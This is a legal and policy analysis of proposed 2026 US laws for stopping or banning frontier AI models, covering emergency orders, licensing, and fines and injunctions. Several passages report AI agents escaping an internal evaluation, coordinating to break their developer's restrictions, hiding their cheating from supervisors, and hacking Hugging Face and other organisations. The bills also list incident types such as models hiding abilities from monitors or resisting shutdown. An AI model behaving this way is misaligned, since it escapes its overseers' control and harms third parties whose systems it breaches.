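The secretary begins with a provisional order, which requires only a "preliminary determination" that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why the danger is too urgent to wait. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and must describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them.

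The developer then has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide, and bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order. The hearing is a limited check because the secretary can also choose the hearing officer.

A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model offline, the secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary must decide that first. If the secretary misses these deadlines, the order lapses, and the secretary cannot issue another provisional order without materially different facts.

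A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The developer can apply to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

Courts can review only final orders, except in certain constitutional challenges to the law itself. The federal district court in Washington can set an order aside if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, a standard that usually favours the government. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

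Suppose a company receives a provisional order on 1 March and requests a hearing on 11 March. The secretary could take until 10 April to decide. A final order issued that day would last until 9 July unless renewed. For the first 40 days, the company could not ask a judge to review the evidence.

The controls on Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick could have imposed the same shutdown by provisional order and lifted it before any judge could review it. He would have had to give Anthropic a description of the danger and, if a fix was possible, of the fix. Congress would have received a copy within three days. The public might still have learned little, because the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

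The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Whether this would rule out another export directive depends on the reason the government gives. Lutnick cited possible use by foreign military intelligence services. A future secretary could cite the same danger without calling it a "catastrophic risk" and argue that the bill did not apply.

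The secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making the finding for a final order, but only if the department has published methods for doing so. This gives the department an incentive not to publish any, since it would then have less to prove. A deadline for publishing the methods would remove that incentive.

An order would also do little about weights already public. It would cover modified versions of a model and bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. It generally would not bind a stranger who had downloaded the weights.

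### How imminent the danger must be

The definition of "imminent catastrophic risk" is broader than the phrase suggests. It covers "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so a disaster need not be about to happen. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

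Read literally, the bill requires the risk to be present now, even if the disaster is months away. A publicly sold model that could help someone design a pathogen would present that risk today, even if nobody was yet trying to use it that way. On this reading, "imminent" adds very little, and the secretary could act much earlier than most accounts of the bill suggest.

A court might not accept that. Judges tend to assume that legislators chose a word like "imminent" for a reason, and this bill uses it to separate the emergency power from the bill's ordinary duties. A cautious secretary would probably want evidence of a specific danger. But the ambiguity is serious, because the whole dispute over whether the power comes too late depends on how "imminent" is read.

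The harm must also arise in one of three ways: the model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; the model carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or the model evades human control. The bill excludes publicly available information only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). Anthropic's main defence in June, that weaker AI models could find the same software flaws, might therefore not help much here.

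### Three other ways to stop a model

The rival proposals differ mainly in who decides and whether anything must have gone wrong already.

| Proposal | Who may stop a model | What they must show | Prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of commerce | A present or impending catastrophic risk | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | That a listed incident has occurred | None, though the secretary must consult two other officials |
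| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe | The judge's |
| Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz draft, September reports | Still under negotiation | Still under negotiation | Possibly a federal court's |

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It covers companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from models that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. These companies would have to be able to shut their models down, and the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after a "covered incident".

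The secretary can use this power only after determining that an incident has occurred. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes it more broadly, as a power over models that the government deems too dangerous. Under the bill's text, a model that could help build a bioweapon would not qualify until an incident occurred. But some incidents require no harm, such as a model hiding its abilities from a monitoring system, resisting a shutdown or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Where harm is required, ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage is enough.

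The bill therefore allows earlier action than the FRONTIER Act against a model that misbehaves, but later action against one that helps a terrorist by following instructions. It also gives the company less protection. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request counts as refused if the secretary does not respond within five days. The company can challenge the order directly in a federal appeals court, but the order has no expiry date.

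Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count. That could exclude the incident Lieu used to argue for the bill, in which OpenAI's models escaped during an internal evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The government could argue that the test stopped being structured once the models had left the controlled environment. The draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the sponsors may not have considered it. They should clarify whether the exclusion still applies after a model escapes a test.

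Anthropic's draft became public on 16 October, when Politico reported that the company had been showing it to legislators. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a copy of a Reuters report, says that a model's release or use could be blocked only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge of the federal district court in Washington before blocking a model. The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending one.

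Anthropic had proposed a broader framework in June, two days before the directive against its own models. It asked Congress to create authority to "block or delay" dangerous deployments and listed AI-accelerated AI development as a fourth danger, according to Quartz (2026). Published accounts of the October draft mention only the other three dangers. Anthropic's experience in June gives it an understandable reason to want a judge involved, but it also has a commercial interest in making its products harder to stop.

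Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. It does seem weaker on the power to stop a model, because the model would presumably stay online while the government argues its case. The FRONTIER Act takes the model offline until the developer has argued for its return. Anthropic's draft would also have evaluators register with the department, which may involve less scrutiny than a licence.

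Anthropic's draft would protect whistleblowers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, but the FRONTIER Act would not. The draft might also require outside evaluation of more companies. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the June framework covered companies that develop very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If the draft keeps those thresholds, it would cover companies too small to need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act.

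The third alternative is a Senate bill that Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar are negotiating. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that companies and advocacy groups were commenting on an unpublished text. Cruz said the bill addressed catastrophic biological or nuclear threats.

Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) gives the fullest account, citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. This resembles the reasonable care standard in SB 1047's final text, but adds federal testers. The senators were also considering a role for the courts if the government wanted to block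 a release, and had not decided how much power the government would have.

That question may have stalled the talks. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a report by Punchbowl, a political news outlet, that disagreements with Anthropic had put a nearly finished deal on hold. Anthropic reportedly wanted public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power.

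### Acting too late or too freely

Critics of the FRONTIER Act's emergency power argue that the bill lets the government learn about dangers but do little about them. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm: stolen weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer. Developers would have to report each of these within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. But the secretary could stop the model only after finding a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage.

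The same gap exists for verifiers. If a verifier concludes that a model's risks outweigh its benefits but that no catastrophe is imminent, the developer can still release the model, and the secretary has no lesser power, such as ordering a month's delay or requiring a particular safeguard. SB 1047's prohibition on unreasonable risk would have applied in this situation. Waiting is most dangerous for models with open weights, because by the time the danger is plainly imminent, a suspension may have no effect.

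Others worry more about how officials would use a broader power. The Cato Institute wants Congress to ensure that decisions like the June directive follow the rule of law, and complained that the public learned of that directive from Anthropic. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the government make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending public access to a model, and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours.

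The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders do not require a finding of ongoing harm. Requiring one would be a mistake for the worst cases, because the government could not stop a model that was about to help somebody release a pathogen until people were ill. The Atlantic Council's other concern, that companies may stop making voluntary disclosures if they expect them to lead to a shutdown, is more persuasive. A stop power therefore works better alongside mandatory reporting, which the FRONTIER Act includes.

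In their August letter, published by Senator Schiff's office, the five Democratic senators objected to unpredictable restrictions but also wrote that the government "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge". Congress could address both concerns by requiring stronger evidence for more severe restrictions. A short delay for testing might need only a verifier's adverse opinion, while a shutdown lasting months would need a judge's approval. The FRONTIER Act already lets the secretary restrict only part of a model's use, but it requires the same showing for a small restriction as for a complete shutdown.

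Requiring a judge from the start would delay action, though not necessarily by much, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency. The harder problem is that a judge would have to assess a technical prediction, perhaps based on classified tests, with little time and no established standard.

### Where the bills stood in the autumn

The FRONTIER Act had not moved past its referral to two House committees by 9 September, according to LegiScan. In mid-September the House had one week left before a break until after the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). President Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he might not sign a new law. On 5 November, Baker Botts still described Anthropic's proposal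 as an early, private draft. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### The example developer under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The example developer's tier under the FRONTIER Act depends on its AI spending. If the $400 million training run were its only AI expense in three years, it would be in the bottom tier and would publish a basic report and launch without needing a framework, audit or verifier. But it has probably also paid for staff, failed experiments and earlier models, which all count, so it may well be in the middle tier or even the top one.

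In the top tier, its verifier would see the inconclusive cyber tests and might recommend longer ones. The company could describe its plans, receive an opinion that they were inadequate, and release the model anyway.

The emergency power could apply to the company in any tier. The company's main fear is that the model might help human hackers. SB 53's final definition may not cover that risk, but the FRONTIER Act does if the help contributes to a cyber weapon and isn't publicly available. Inconclusive tests would be weak evidence for a final order, but a secretary with some other warning sign might consider them enough for a provisional one. The government could then use the 45 days to run its own tests. If the results were still unclear at the end, the order should probably lapse and the company could launch the model.

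If Anthropic's draft kept the June thresholds, it would probably cover the company, unless the company earned little of its revenue from AI and had a small AI research budget. An outside evaluator would examine the model and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department. Business Today says the draft mirrors language in California's laws. If that language includes SB 53's definition of a cyberattack, coaching human hackers might again fall outside the definition.

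Even if the definition applied, the department would have to convince a judge that a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent, with tests that had not shown whether the model could cause one. The department would probably lose, and the company could sell the model in the meantime.

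## Proposals of 2026 to ban or pre-approve release

The FRONTIER Act and competing bills would let a company release a model without approval and give the government a way to stop it later. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, pause the development of other advanced systems, and then require federal approval to deploy them. Representative Ro Khanna, Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed and Senator Mark Warner outlined their own proposals, but no bill text is known for any of the three.

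| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Whether it has a deployment condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in both chambers on 23 September | Yes, a licence for advanced systems, plus a ban on superintelligence that no finding can lift |
| Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act | Announced on 28 September | Probably, since it would punish people who deploy an "unauthorized" system |
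| El-Sayed's framework | Announced | A ban on two kinds of system, with no known approval process for the rest |
| Warner's SAFE AI Act | Announced in July as part of a framework | Unclear, because release may not depend on the testing |

### The ban, the pause and the new department

In March, Sanders proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would have stopped the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. He and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their superintelligence bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September, with a narrower definition. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives 3 September as the date of introduction, but that day's announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban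 Artificial Superintelligence*, called the bill "forthcoming".

The Sanders and Casar bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. The sponsors' release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines this as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or one capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The ban would apply even if a developer showed that its system was safe. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system that already existed.

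The pause would affect far more companies. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act. Senator Wiener estimated that the largest models of early 2024 had used about 10^25. The pause would start at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. According to the sponsors' release, processes for reviewing models would also have to be in place.

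This gives the president a lot of control over how long the pause lasts. A president could prolong it by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing lax rules. "Fully staffed" is also a strange test, since a large department nearly always has vacancies. A court would probably accept some vacancies, but the bill should say how many.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, according to Stan. The Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) says advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. These may be separate requirements, one for the company and one for each model, or two descriptions of the same requirement. Either way, the bill would create a licensing system, because the department could refuse. The sponsors'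 release does not specify what a developer would have to show about a model or how quickly the department would have to answer. By contrast, the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill listed scoring factors and set a deadline.

### Whether current systems are already superintelligent

Whether the ban would have covered existing chatbots depends heavily on which version of the definition one uses. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence as a system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Leading chatbots already write, translate, program and answer exam questions at least as well as most people. A prosecutor could have argued that this was a broad range of tasks, and that the ban therefore covered products with millions of users.

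The 23 September release removed "match" and changed "a broad range" to "most domains". These changes make it harder to argue that current systems qualify, but they leave open whether the comparison is with an average adult or with the best expert in each field. A system could easily exceed an average adult in most domains but the best expert in very few. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a domain. A language model would come closer to qualifying if tax law and contract law counted as two domains and plumbing as one than if all legal work counted as a single domain.

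The second half of the definition, about disempowering humanity, is hard to apply for a different reason. Nobody can run a realistic test of whether a system could overthrow a government. A developer would have to infer the answer from narrower abilities such as hacking, deception and long-term planning.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of AI bills, describes the definition of superintelligence differently. It lists the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down, "among other criteria". Current systems show some of these abilities. Any good coding assistant speeds up AI research a little, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July. The evidence that current systems resist shutdown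 is weaker, because the summer's incidents mostly involved agents evading restrictions. If any one of these abilities were enough to meet the definition, companies would have to destroy models they sell today.

The firm's list seems closer to the capabilities that the department would look for and remove than to the definition of what the bill bans outright. Casar said in the release that the bill would also halt "other dangerous AI capabilities", such as developing biochemical weapons or building new AI in place of humans. The release describes the department as supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, a separate task from destroying superintelligence.

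Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors say in their release that AI models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research into smarter AI. These claims help show that AI is dangerous, but they make it harder to present the ban as covering only future systems. Hacking or research skills alone would not make a system superintelligent under the two-part definition, so the objection fails if it assumes they would. It is more convincing as a complaint that the ban's scope is uncertain, because individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not tell people clearly enough what it forbids. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* calls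 superintelligence a "nebulous term".

### A finished model with unclear cyber tests

The example developer's model used thirty times the compute needed to count as advanced AI. If the bill became law the day after training finished, the company could not train a successor and probably could not keep improving this model. It is less clear whether the company could sell the model, because the sponsors describe a pause on development. If sales were still lawful, the company would have a strong reason to launch before the department could open and ask for the test results. Once the pause ended, the company would need the department's permission to continue.

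The inconclusive cyber tests would matter at that stage. The department could refuse approval until the company ran better ones.

The same tests would be little help in determining whether the model was superintelligent. A model that could shut down a power grid would be very dangerous even if it didn't exceed humans in most domains, and the attack would fall far short of disempowering humanity. The company would have to compare its model with people across law, medicine, engineering and many other fields. Safeguards might not help the company, since a model that refuses to use an ability still has it, but they would have counted in the company's favour under SB 1047's final text.

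If the government prosecuted, it would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the model met the definition. The company might win, but few executives would want to risk a conviction that depended on how a court interpreted "most domains".

### Arguments for a ban

Supporters argue that governments will not get a second chance if a system escapes human control. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wrote that governments should act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot". If that is right, a stop power is inadequate, because by the time officials recognised the danger, the system might be able to resist them. A ban on development is also easier to justify than a ban on release alone, since such a system could do harm while still inside the company that built it.

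Some employees of AI companies agree. The Los Angeles Times quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly and did not want anyone to take that gamble. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. These two examples do not show how common such views are among their colleagues.

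Sanders's office also pointed to the companies' own promises. Meta had said it would "stop development", OpenAI that it would "halt further development", and Anthropic that it would pause scaling or delay deployment if its safeguards were inadequate for its models. These promises support the pause better than the permanent ban, because the companies said they would stop while safeguards were missing, which is roughly how the pause works. None of them promised to refrain from building a superintelligent system that it could control.

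### Arguments against it

The most common objection is that China would continue while American companies stopped. Sanders replied that the United States could negotiate a treaty with China, as Reagan did with Gorbachev on nuclear weapons. But the bill would impose the American ban and pause immediately and make an international agreement a goal of US policy, whereas Reagan did not give up American missiles before negotiating.

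Supporters can answer that an uncontrollable system gives no advantage to the country that builds it first. If the premise is true, this is a good reply for superintelligence, but it is weaker for the pause, which would cover models at the scale of early 2024 that companies use for ordinary work.

Republican leaders doubted that Congress should regulate at all. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson hoped any safeguards would be voluntary, and had called Congress "obviously less qualified" than the people developing AI. President Trump said that technology executives would not let anything go wrong because their companies were at stake. Johnson's point is a reason for Congress to hire experts, which the Sanders-Casar bill would do through its department. Trump's argument is limited, as it would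 be for any dangerous industry, because a company can lose no more than its own value, while a catastrophe could do far greater harm to everyone else.

### Khanna, El-Sayed and Warner

Khanna, who co-sponsored the Sanders-Casar bill, told CNBC on 28 September that he would introduce a bill of his own. Common Dreams reports that, until the government creates safeguards, the bill would ban AI that can improve itself and change its objectives without human input. A new federal agency would place independent auditors inside every frontier company, who would report directly to the agency. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, developers choose their own verifiers.

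The bill would also punish developers who knowingly "deploy an unauthorized system". That wording suggests that developers would need a licence before release, but it is not clear from the published accounts who would grant it or which models would need one. Khanna's proposed offence of "crimes against humanity" would apply only after a model had destroyed a civilian population, so it would punish harm rather than set a condition on release.

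The ban's reach would depend on the phrase "without human input". AI systems already write code that helps researchers build better models. The ban would presumably not cover those systems if people still choose the experiments and approve the results. Crowell & Moring describes the plan as covering models *capable* of recursive self-improvement, which is broader. Under that description, a company might have to withdraw a strong coding model because someone could connect it to a training system and leave it running.

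El-Sayed, a Democrat elected to the Senate from Michigan in November, built his framework on the Sanders-Casar proposal. He would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, create an independent safety agency and require companies to report breaches. Crowell & Moring's account describes no requirement that the agency approve models outside the two bans before release.

Warner's SAFE AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process for testing and verifying models. In June he had asked why companies could release models such as Fable 5 without testing, so he may want testing to be compulsory. But the law firm's description of the act includes no requirement that developers take part, wait for the results or achieve a particular result. Unless developers must at least take part, the act would not impose a deployment condition. The act would also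 prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. Unless it exempted researchers, this ban could discourage work like Amazon's, which exposed a gap in Fable 5's safeguards.

### What the summer's incidents changed

Sanders and Casar cited the escape of AI agents as a main reason for their bill. In July, according to Sanders's office, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. The agents hacked Hugging Face, and MeriTalk reports that OpenAI later admitted they had also accessed four other services. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken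 into three organisations' systems, and Meta disclosed a similar case.

Legislators responded quickly to the incidents. Casar and other House Democrats called for a hearing in early August. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties urged their leaders in September to speed up pending AI bills. The incidents made loss of control easier to explain to colleagues, who had previously heard about it mostly as a prediction.

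The incidents are weaker evidence for a rule about release. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so a law that applied only when a company offered a model to customers would not have stopped them. The incidents support controls on development and internal use, which the Sanders-Casar bill would impose but many deployment conditions would not.

### The November election and the veto

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, taking at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Sanders-Casar bill and the other pending bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January.

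In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. This is poor evidence of support for licensing AI models, because the question combined AI with data centres. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, which suggests that many were thinking about power, water and land.

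The election did bring in members who want stricter rules, including El-Sayed and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and won a House seat. Wiener's federal agenda includes independently verified safety standards and fines for violating them, but Crowell & Moring's summary of it does not mention a ban on releasing dangerous models. A new House caucus on AI safety, led by two Democrats and a Republican, has more than two dozen members.

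Democrats have not agreed on how to proceed. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, had declined to rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own authority. Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI.

Trump remains president, and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat supported the bill, an override would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even before a veto, most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. A permanent ban with prison sentences is unlikely to win that many Republicans, and it may not unite the Democrats.

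The FRONTIER Act started with more Republican support, but that support may be weakening. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. The reported changes would not require approval before release.

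## Penalties and injunctions behind the duties

The fines in these laws and bills vary widely. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation of SB 53, while under the FRONTIER Act a company that defied an emergency order could owe $10 million a day. Some of the texts also let a court stop a release, which matters more than the size of the fine when the model is dangerous.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Who may sue | Must harm come first? | Can a court stop a release? |
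|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | 10% of development cost without labour, then 30% | State attorney general | Not for fines; court orders need harm or an imminent threat | Yes, on that condition |
| SB 1047, enrolled | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | State attorney general | The main fines need harm or an imminent threat; injunctions do not | Yes |
| RAISE Act, as passed | $10 million, then $30 million | State attorney general | No | Yes |
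| RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million, then $3 million | State attorney general | No | Unclear, and the ban on dangerous releases is gone |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | No | The penalty clause provides only for fines |
| SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million | State attorney general | Apparently not | Published summaries mention only fines |
| S. 2938 | None; the minimum is $1 million a day | Not specified | No | Not specified |
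| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | $1 million a day per violation | US attorney general and participating state ones | No | Only to enforce a duty, such as publishing a report |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | $10 million a day, plus criminal penalties | US attorney general | No | Yes |

### A fine after release and an injunction before it

A fine makes breaking the law more expensive but leaves the model on the market. A company that paid New York's original $10 million fine could have kept selling a dangerous model, at the risk of a second, larger fine. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A company that ignores one is in contempt of court, and the judge can impose further fines or jail the people responsible.

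To stop a launch, an attorney general would normally need a preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant before trial, or a temporary restraining order, which can be obtained within hours. A permanent injunction requires a final judgment, and by then the company might have replaced the model with a newer one.

The California Supreme Court set out the test for preliminary injunctions of this kind in a 1983 case about a hazardous waste site. If a law specifically provides for injunctions and the government shows a reasonable probability of winning, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then compares the actual harms on each side. New York judges generally ask whether the applicant is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable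 harm without the order, and which side has more to lose. They have often excused the state from proving irreparable harm when a statute authorises the injunction.

Under the enrolled version of SB 1047, the attorney general would therefore have needed a reasonable probability of proving that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As under the RAISE Act, the attorney general would not have had to prove that an attack was likely.

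The example developer's inconclusive cyber tests would make this difficult but not hopeless. An expert witness might testify that the company had stopped testing early to meet a launch date, and that releasing the model without conclusive results was unreasonable. The company would reply that it would lose customers if it delayed the release, and that the state had no evidence of a dangerous capability. A judge could also issue a narrower order, for example one that let the company sell access to the model but barred it from publishing the weights until it had finished testing.

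An attorney general trying to block a launch might have found it harder to learn of the launch in time than to win the case. SB 1047's enrolled text gave a developer until 30 days after release to send the attorney general its statement of compliance, and the RAISE Act did not require notice of a launch date. Unless the company announced the launch well in advance, the attorney general would have had to learn of it from a leak or a worried employee. An injunction after launch would have come too late if the company had already published the weights.

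### How SB 1047 lost its fines before harm

*SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing, describes the bill's remedies at that stage. A court could issue an injunction, order the company to delete the model and its weights, order a full shutdown, or award damages to people the violation hurt, but only in response to harm or "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The committee described no such limit on fines, so the state could apparently have fined a company for skipping its safety tests even if the model had never hurt anyone.

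The June bill also made it hard to avoid paying penalties by putting a model in a subsidiary with no assets. Related companies could each be liable for the full amount, and a court could disregard their corporate structure if they had set it up to limit their liability unreasonably or if it would frustrate recovery.

Wiener agreed in June to rework enforcement with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. One amended version, in the California Legislature's *Bill Text*, let both the attorney general and the state's Labor Commissioner sue. According to the summary in the enrolled bill, only the attorney general can sue.

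The larger change came in August, after Anthropic objected to allowing lawsuits before any harm had occurred. National Law Review describes the resulting fines as covering violations that caused death, bodily harm or significant property damage. The enrolled text also allowed them for violations that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped its tests without causing such harm or threat no longer risked one of the main fines.

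The August amendments thus moved the harm requirement from injunctions to fines. This weakened the state's power to punish carelessness that had not yet hurt anyone. But if the committee described the June text correctly, the amendments also made it easier to stop a dangerous release, because the attorney general no longer had to show harm or an imminent threat to get an injunction. Anthropic presumably did not want injunctions to become easier to get.

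The difference may have been small in practice, because a court might well have treated the release of a plainly dangerous model as an imminent threat under the June text too. The change would have mattered most where the danger was uncertain, as in the example developer's case.

The amendments also changed how the fine is calculated. In June the cap was a percentage of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. That cost might have included data and failed experiments. By the time the bill passed, the cap was based on the cost of the computing power used for training, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That figure is easier to establish in court but probably lower. For the example developer, the maximum fine would be $40 million for a first violation and $120 million for a later one.

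### What New York's amendments left

The RAISE Act as passed had simpler enforcement provisions. In AGORA's text, the attorney general could seek a fine that depended on the severity of the violation, an injunction, or a declaration that the company had broken the law. None of these required anyone to have been hurt first, so the attorney general could have asked a court to block a release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

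The amendments cut both maximum fines by 90 percent. Cooley gives the new figures but does not mention injunctions, so it is uncertain whether the express power to seek them survived. Even if it did, it would no longer let a court block a model's release as too dangerous, because the amendments removed the prohibition on such releases.

An injunction could still help enforce the remaining duties. New York's Executive Law separately lets the attorney general ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality in business. If a large developer kept operating without the required disclosure statement, the attorney general could probably get an order that it stop operating until it filed the statement and paid its fee.

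By the same reasoning, a court with general powers over unlawful business practices might order a company to keep a promise in its own framework to withhold a dangerous model. California's unfair competition law gives the attorney general a similar argument under SB 53. This route is untested, and it would work only against a company that had made a precise promise and not yet changed it.

### Daily fines and criminal penalties in the federal bills

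The U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 requires a fine of at least $1 million, with no maximum, for each day that a developer fails to take part in the testing programme, withholds requested material or deploys a model in breach of those duties. A company that handed over one set of documents a week late would owe at least $7 million, even if the delay had made no difference to safety. A court could not go below the minimum for a trivial breach without finding some other legal ground.

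The bill also does not specify who would collect the fine or whether it is civil or criminal. The Justice Department would presumably bring the case. If judges treated the fine as criminal, prosecutors would have to prove the violation beyond a reasonable doubt. The bill does not mention injunctions, which is surprising for a bill that bans deployment.

The FRONTIER Act instead lets a judge impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day that a violation continues counts as a separate violation. This applies to the reporting, framework and audit duties, and to most of a very large developer's duties towards its verifier. The U.S. House text adds a separate fine of $10,000 a day for a large developer that operates without a current disclosure statement, includes false information in the statement or does not pay its fee.

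State attorneys general who have opted in to receive reports could also sue, but they would normally have to notify the US attorney general first. A federal suit against a company would prevent participating states from starting their own cases over the same violations and would pause any existing state case. If a court dismissed the federal case without deciding it, the state case could continue.

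Both levels of government could seek an injunction to make a developer comply. Because the bill requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, a court could stop a company from releasing a model that its framework required it to withhold. It could also block a launch until the company published its transparency report, but not merely because the verifier thought the model too dangerous.

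Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. A fine for ignoring a verifier's recommendations would be one way to do this.

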